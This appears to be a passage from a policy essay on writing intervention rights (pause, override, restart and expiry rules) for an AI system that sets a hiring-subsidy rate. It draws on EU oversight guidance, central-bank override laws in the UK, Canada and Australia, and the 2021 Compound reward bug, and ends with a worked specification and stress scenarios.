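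The best argument for a mandate is probably that it gives someone the means to intervene. Without a legal duty, a supplier might deliver a system that officials can't interrupt, however skilled they are. This argument supports Article 14's requirements on stopping and overriding a system. It doesn't show that officials will use those powers at the right time, so it is compatible with the tests that Green and Walter want.

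The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar middle position in its 2025 report. Under the report's standard, oversight is effective only if it measurably improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The report is advice and doesn't offer a legal interpretation of Article 14.

Under this standard, reviewers need enough time to react, an interface that helps them intervene, and real authority to override the system. The EDPS illustrates the need for authority with the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to grade students in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, but the external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

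The system, too, should stop or limit itself when it faces a situation it can't handle, and pass unclear cases to a person. The EDPS also recommends that it explain its outputs and report how confident it is. Reporting confidence would do little for economic policy if the scores are as uninformative as those of the simulated Fed committee.

Where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system decides by itself and to protect people accordingly. The labour ministry could apply this presumption to its subsidy rate even though no law requires it. Before the first proposal arrives, it would have to ask whether the policy would still be safe if the official approved every rate without reading it.

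## How should rights to intervene be written before deployment?

If the ministry can't count on the official who reads the proposals, it has to rely on powers it wrote down before the system started. An *intervention right* is a written power to pause the system, override a proposal or reverse a policy, and it specifies who may act, when, and within what limits. The closest existing models are laws that let an elected government overrule its central bank, though these were written for human decision-makers.

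### Three powers to overrule a central bank

Section 19 of the Bank of England Act (*Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998) lets the UK Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy. The Treasury must consult the governor and be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require the directions. Canada's finance minister can issue a written directive after a disagreement with the central bank, under section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985). In Australia, the treasurer and the central bank's board must first try to agree. If they fail, section 11 of the *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1959) lets the government set the policy by order.

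| | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Extreme economic circumstances | A difference of opinion | A difference of opinion that talks don't resolve |
| Publicity | The Treasury lays the order before Parliament | The minister publishes the directive at once and lays it before Parliament within 15 days, or soon after it next sits | The treasurer tables the order and a statement from each side within 15 sitting days |
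| Parliamentary approval | Both Houses within 28 days, or the order lapses | None | None |
| Duration | Three months at most | A period stated in the directive, with no maximum | No limit |

No government appears to have used any of these powers, so the comparison rests on their wording.

The Treasury itself decides whether circumstances are extreme enough to meet the British trigger, so the trigger is less strict than it sounds. Tax Research UK's *The government can set interest rates* (2022), a blog post, argued that unaffordable mortgage bills for millions of households would qualify. The vote and the expiry date are firmer limits, but they also have gaps. The 28 days don't include long parliamentary breaks, so an order made at the start of a six-week recess could last ten weeks without approval. Section 19 also doesn't stop the Treasury from issuing the same order again once it expires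 after three months.

Strict limits on a power achieve little if its holder can get the same result through another power with looser limits. According to *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), the reserve power is one of four powers the Treasury has to direct the Bank. A ministry that writes an intervention right should therefore list every existing power over the policy and say which still apply.

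Of the three laws, only Australia's requires both sides to explain themselves. The treasurer must also tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy, which makes it harder for ministers to blame the bank later.

### Australia's dispute about keeping the power

A 2023 review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended abolishing the power. The review argued that keeping it would undermine the bank's credibility, according to The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure*. The government introduced a bill to abolish the power that November. Grudnoff (2024), in *RBA Reform Bill*, a submission from the Australia Institute think tank, called this an error because the power serves an important function. In a dissenting report on the bill, the Australian Greens called the power "an essential democratic safeguard" for mortgage holders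 and renters.

Treasurer Jim Chalmers then offered to keep the power but limit it "to emergency circumstances and not just differences of opinion", according to AAP's *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms*. In November 2024 he made a deal with the Greens instead. They dropped their demand for an immediate rate cut and the government kept section 11, according to InvestorDaily's *RBA slated for 1 March transformation*.

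The proposal to limit the Reserve Bank override to emergencies never became law. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* moved the bank's duty to keep the government informed to a new section but left the override unchanged. InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) still described the override as an "emergency power".

The wording of section 11 mattered two years later, when the bank's board voted 6–3 on 3 November 2026 to raise its interest rate to 4.85%, the fifth rise that year. The Australia Institute called on politicians to overrule it, and its news site, The Point, reported the call in *Recession fears spark calls for Albanese to overturn RBA rate rise*. Section 11 requires only a disagreement, so politicians could overrule the board even if a 4.9% unemployment rate is not an emergency.

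The campaign also shows how easily people misread such a power. In its petition *Overrule the RBA's latest rate rise and steer Australia away from recession!*, the Australia Institute asks Parliament to overrule the bank, but Section 11 gives that power to the government. Parliament only receives the documents afterwards.

The review's argument about credibility is hard to test. Australia had the override power during both the high inflation of the 1970s and the much lower inflation after the 1990s, so the power alone can't explain either. The Greens' argument justifies some kind of override, but not one without a time limit or a vote.

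### Compound's nine days

An override can also come too late because the rules make every change slow. This happened in 2021 to Compound, a set of blockchain programs through which people lend and borrow cryptocurrency without a bank. Compound follows fixed code and involves no AI. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on changes to the code, and the programs reward lenders and borrowers with COMP.

Compound's token holders approved an update by 729,781 votes to none, and it took effect on 29 September. A bug in it let some users claim far more COMP tokens than they had earned. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* put the early claims at up to about 168,000 tokens, worth around $50 million. Robert Leshner, founder of the company that originally developed Compound, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change required a seven-day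 process. He said the bug would, at worst, affect 280,000 tokens, worth about $80 million.

The delay was there to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, as Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains, but it also applied to repairs.

Within hours of the discovery, someone proposed suspending all COMP rewards. The proposal won 87% of the vote, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken outside programs that relied on claiming COMP. A narrower fix took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update.

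A week later, Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reported that users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed tokens and that about 200,000 more were still outstanding. The total of about 363,000 exceeds Leshner's worst case by about 83,000, so more tokens must have reached the faulty program after his estimate. At the price implied by his figures, the total was worth about $104 million, and the outstanding tokens about $57 million.

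The delay explains only part of the failure. The same process had given token holders time to inspect the faulty update, and they approved it unanimously. Even if they could have suspended rewards on the first day, doing so would have caused other damage, because nobody had designed Compound to be paused.

### A fast pause and a slow change

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose the hiring-subsidy system develops a serious fault once every five years that does €1 million of harm a day. Suppose also that once every four years someone tries to push through an abusive change that would cost €100 million.

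If every intervention requires 30 days' notice, each fault runs for 30 days and costs €30 million, or €6 million a year on average. But the notice also gives opponents time to block half of the abusive changes, which saves €12.5 million a year. The notice period therefore saves a net €6.5 million a year.

The ministry could do better by letting an official pause the system within a day while still requiring 30 days' notice for any new rate. A fault would then cost €1 million on the first day. If the fallback policy does €0.2 million of harm a day for the other 29 days, the total is €6.8 million per fault, or about €1.4 million a year. The whole arrangement would then be worth about €11 million a year. If the fallback did as much harm as the fault, the pause would save nothing.

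This works because a pause only switches to a policy that everyone knew in advance, which gives its holder little to exploit.

After the Compound bug, *Issue 47* of Tally's newsletter discussed other remedies. One was an emergency mechanism like the one at Compound's competitor Aave, which was somewhat centralised and could bypass normal votes. Another was a fast track with a shorter delay but a higher approval threshold. Both allow quick code changes, so they protect less against abuse than a simple pause, but a fast track is still useful when a pause isn't enough.

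Canada's central-bank law also separates ordinary from urgent action. A change to the bank's policy on which securities it buys takes effect only seven days after the change is published. If the governor sees "severe and unusual stress" in the financial system, the bank can buy other securities immediately. This power depends more on the governor's good judgement than a power to pause would, because it lets the bank act.

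### Who may act, and on what evidence

Rights to intervene should be assigned to posts instead of named people, and each holder should have a deputy. Australia's law does this for ordinary interest-rate decisions. The deputy governor chairs the meeting when the governor is absent, the members present choose a chair if both are away, and five of the nine members are enough to decide. If a ministry authorizes only one official to intervene, a faulty system may keep running while that person is away.

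At least one person with the right to intervene should work outside the ministry. The government kept Robodebt going for years after being warned about it, partly because it had counted on the savings.

A useful trigger specifies a number, a source and a period. For example, "more than 10% of the subsidised jobs that began last quarter ended within four weeks, according to payment records" leaves little room for argument. If the trigger is "serious underperformance", supporters of the policy can always argue that the problems aren't yet serious enough.

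No list of triggers can cover every event, so the ministry also needs a separate power to respond to unforeseen events. With numerical triggers alone, an official who hears of mass factory closures on Monday has to wait for the statistics. Using the separate power would require only a written reason, but a pause under it should end sooner than a triggered one unless someone else confirms it. The ministry still needs the numerical triggers, because a power based on judgement alone would resemble Australia's section 11.

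The standard of evidence for an intervention should depend on the cost of intervening wrongly and the cost of failing to intervene. If failing to pause a faulty system costs nine times as much as an unnecessary pause, supervisors should pause whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%, by the same reasoning as for refusing a proposal. If permanently ending a sound system costs €60 million and keeping a faulty one under close watch costs €40 million, supervisors should be at least 60% sure the system is faulty before ending it. A single standard for both decisions would make pauses too rare or terminations too common. The ministry should fix both standards in advance, like its alarm thresholds.

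### Limits on the rate, and a fallback

The rate can still drift slowly under a floor, a ceiling and a limit on each quarter's change. A system allowed to move the rate by 2 percentage points a quarter can move it by 8 points in a year. A second limit of, say, 3 points in any four quarters would block the fourth consecutive quarterly rise of 1 point. The limits also have to cover eligibility and payment dates.

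The fallback policy has to be complete enough to apply immediately. In Britain, a Treasury order under section 19 suspends the Bank of England's legal objectives. The Bank's *The BoE statutory monetary policy objectives* quotes these as price stability and, subject to that, support for the government's economic policy. Section 19 doesn't replace them, so the Treasury's order would have to set a new objective in the middle of a crisis. A ministry should keep the intended outcome in force during a pause and change only who chooses the rate.

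Compound's cancelled suspension shows why, before launch, the ministry should also list everyone whose work depends on the subsidy system, such as payroll companies that claim for employers, and make sure that their software still works during a pause.

### How an intervention ends

Time limits prevent a temporary measure from becoming permanent by default. When a British order expires, control returns to the Bank, which is reasonable because the Bank may have done nothing wrong. An AI system paused because of a fault may still have that fault three months later, so it shouldn't restart just because the pause has expired.

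But if the system never restarts without permission, a minister who dislikes it can pause it and then do nothing. The rules should therefore set a deadline for deciding whether to restart it. If nobody decides by then, the fallback policy continues and the decision passes to a parliamentary committee.

The people who approve a restart should not be those who built the system or whose budget depends on it. They need to know what went wrong and have proof that the corrected version handles the same inputs properly, which a good result on other data wouldn't show. The restart can also be gradual. For example, Compound's fix of 8 October let rewards continue for users outside the affected markets, and a later proposal was meant to restore them for everyone.

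An intervention should be made public immediately, and the reasons soon after. Canadian law requires a directive to be published immediately but doesn't mention reasons. Australia requires reasons but allows 15 sitting days to provide them, which can take months if parliament goes into recess. Publication can occasionally do harm, so Canada lets its central bank delay notice of emergency purchases until the notice would no longer add materially to financial stress. Such an exception needs a time limit, or a ministry could delay indefinitely to avoid embarrassment.

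Rehearsals show whether rights to intervene work in practice. Australia's government has had the power to overrule its central bank since 1945 but has never used it, so nobody knows how long the process would take or how banks would react. Overruling a central bank is hard to rehearse, but a ministry can practise pausing a policy in one region. A drill at Compound might have revealed, before anyone needed a suspension, that one would break other programs.

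Finally, the system's permission to operate should have an expiry date, so that supporters must assemble a majority to keep the system, rather than critics having to assemble one to end it. The rights to intervene should continue after the system ends, until the ministry has made the last payment that the system influenced.

### A specification for the hiring subsidy

The numbers below are invented but consistent with the earlier examples. The subsidy is 32% of wages at launch, and each percentage point costs €1 million a month. The review panel consists of the head of the independent budget office, the national auditor and a labour economist chosen by parliament.

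| Element | What the ministry writes |
|---|---|
| Intended outcome | After a year, employment among low-paid workers is 1 percentage point higher than it would be without the subsidy. Jobs shorter than four weeks don't count. |
| Limits on the system | A rate between 20% and 40%, moving at most 2 points a quarter and 3 points in any four quarters. Spending of at most €450 million a year. No control over eligibility or payment dates. |
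| Fallback policy | The current rate until the end of the quarter, unless it caused the pause. After that 25%, or 35% while unemployment is at least 1 point above its lowest level of the past 12 months. Existing commitments continue. |
| Who may pause | The duty official, a named deputy or the head of the budget office, each acting alone. The pause takes effect within one working day. |
| Automatic pause | A proposal outside the limits, an unapproved model version, or more than 10% of last quarter's subsidised jobs ending within four weeks. |
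| Compulsory inquiry | A lottery comparison that shows a gain below 0.67 points, or a running total of employment shortfalls above 2. The panel reports within 60 days. |
| Unforeseen events | Any holder may pause for a written reason. After ten working days the system resumes unless the panel confirms the pause. |
| Changing the rate | The minister may set a rate between 20% and 40% after 30 days' notice and a committee vote, for at most three months in any twelve. A two-thirds vote cuts the notice to five days. No increase may start in the six months before an election without a two-thirds vote. |
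| Publication | Notice of a pause or change the same day, and reasons within five working days, with the system's proposal and any objections. The panel may delay these by at most 30 days. |
| Restart | The panel decides within 90 days. It needs a written cause, a successful rerun of the failed case and one quarter of silent operation. The rate may then move only 1 point a quarter for six months. If the panel misses the deadline, the fallback continues and the committee must vote. |
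| Rehearsal | One region uses the fallback for one quarter each year. Two unannounced pause drills a year, one of them with only the deputy available. |
| Expiry | The system's authority ends after three years unless parliament renews it. |

The panel's 90-day deadline in this table is too short, because the silent operation takes a full quarter and leaves almost no time to find the cause. The ministry should extend the deadline to 180 days. A rehearsal that included a restart would also have exposed this mistake.

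### A slow deviation

Suppose the subsidy raises employment by half a point instead of 1 point. The rate stays within its limits and no automatic pause occurs.

The eligibility lottery gives the ministry its best chance of noticing that the subsidy is falling short. With 119,000 low-paid workers in each group, the difference in their employment rates has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If the true gain is half a point, the result has an 80% chance of falling below 0.67 points and triggering an inquiry. The inquiry would start after about 18 months, because employers need a year to respond, the measurement takes a quarter, and tax records may take another quarter to arrive. A second comparison a year later, using newly drawn groups, would raise the chance of triggering an inquiry to 96%, still within the three years. However, testing twice would also give a sound subsidy about a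 10% chance of triggering an unnecessary inquiry.

The lottery would not reveal the failure if employers hired eligible workers in place of others without adding jobs. National employment would then be a full point below the forecast, and the running total would pass its threshold after about three quarters on average. That threshold would also produce a false alarm about once every four and a half years, which seems acceptable for an alarm that starts an inquiry without pausing anything.

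The specification therefore handles this deviation fairly well, but only because the ministry is willing to exclude 119,000 people from the subsidy each time. Without the lottery, it would have to depend on the less reliable running total.

### A sudden shock

Two weeks into a quarter, a large manufacturer closes its plants and 60,000 people lose their jobs. The system's data predate the closures. Even with data on the closures, it could raise the rate only to 34% next quarter and 35% within a year.

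The duty official pauses the system the next day under the power for unforeseen events. A flat fallback of 25% would cut the subsidy by 7 points just as employers stopped hiring. Under the rule in the table, the rate instead stays at 32% until the quarter ends, then moves to 35% if unemployment has risen by a full point. If unemployment figures arrive late, the rate could still drop to 25% for a while, but the minister can prevent this by setting a rate herself.

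Suppose she wants 40%. She would normally need 30 days' notice and a committee vote, but if two-thirds of the committee agree, she can do it in five days. Three months at 40% would cost €24 million more than at 32%, which the annual budget can cover. If she wants 45%, she needs a new law. The ministry accepts this drawback of the ceiling in exchange for protection in ordinary years.

### A supervisor acting for political gain

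A minister who raises the subsidy before an election may hope that the jobs appear before the vote and the bill comes after it. The Fraser Institute's *Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* describes a similar pattern with monetary policy and inflation.

Four months before an election, the minister tries to raise the rate from 32% to 40%. She needs a two-thirds vote, which in most parliaments means some support from the opposition. If the government can choose the election date, she could raise the rate first and call the election a month later. The three-month limit doesn't prevent the damage, but it caps the cost at €24 million.

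Pausing the system gains her little in normal times, because the fallback rate is lower than 32%, but it could benefit her in a slump. If the system had chosen 29%, a pause would raise the rate to 35% and cost an extra €6 million a month. She would have to find a holder willing to pause the system, and she would have to persuade the panel to confirm the pause. The statistics office would also have to report the rise in unemployment.

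She might also do nothing when the system is too generous. The head of the budget office can then pause it without her consent, provided she can't easily dismiss that person. Less visibly, she could ask the supplier to adjust the model so that it proposes higher rates. She would first have to get the new version approved, because an unapproved version triggers an automatic pause. The table doesn't show who approves new versions, and the ministry should give that job to the panel.

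A government that controls parliament could still repeal the specification, but it would have to do so in public and would suffer some political damage.
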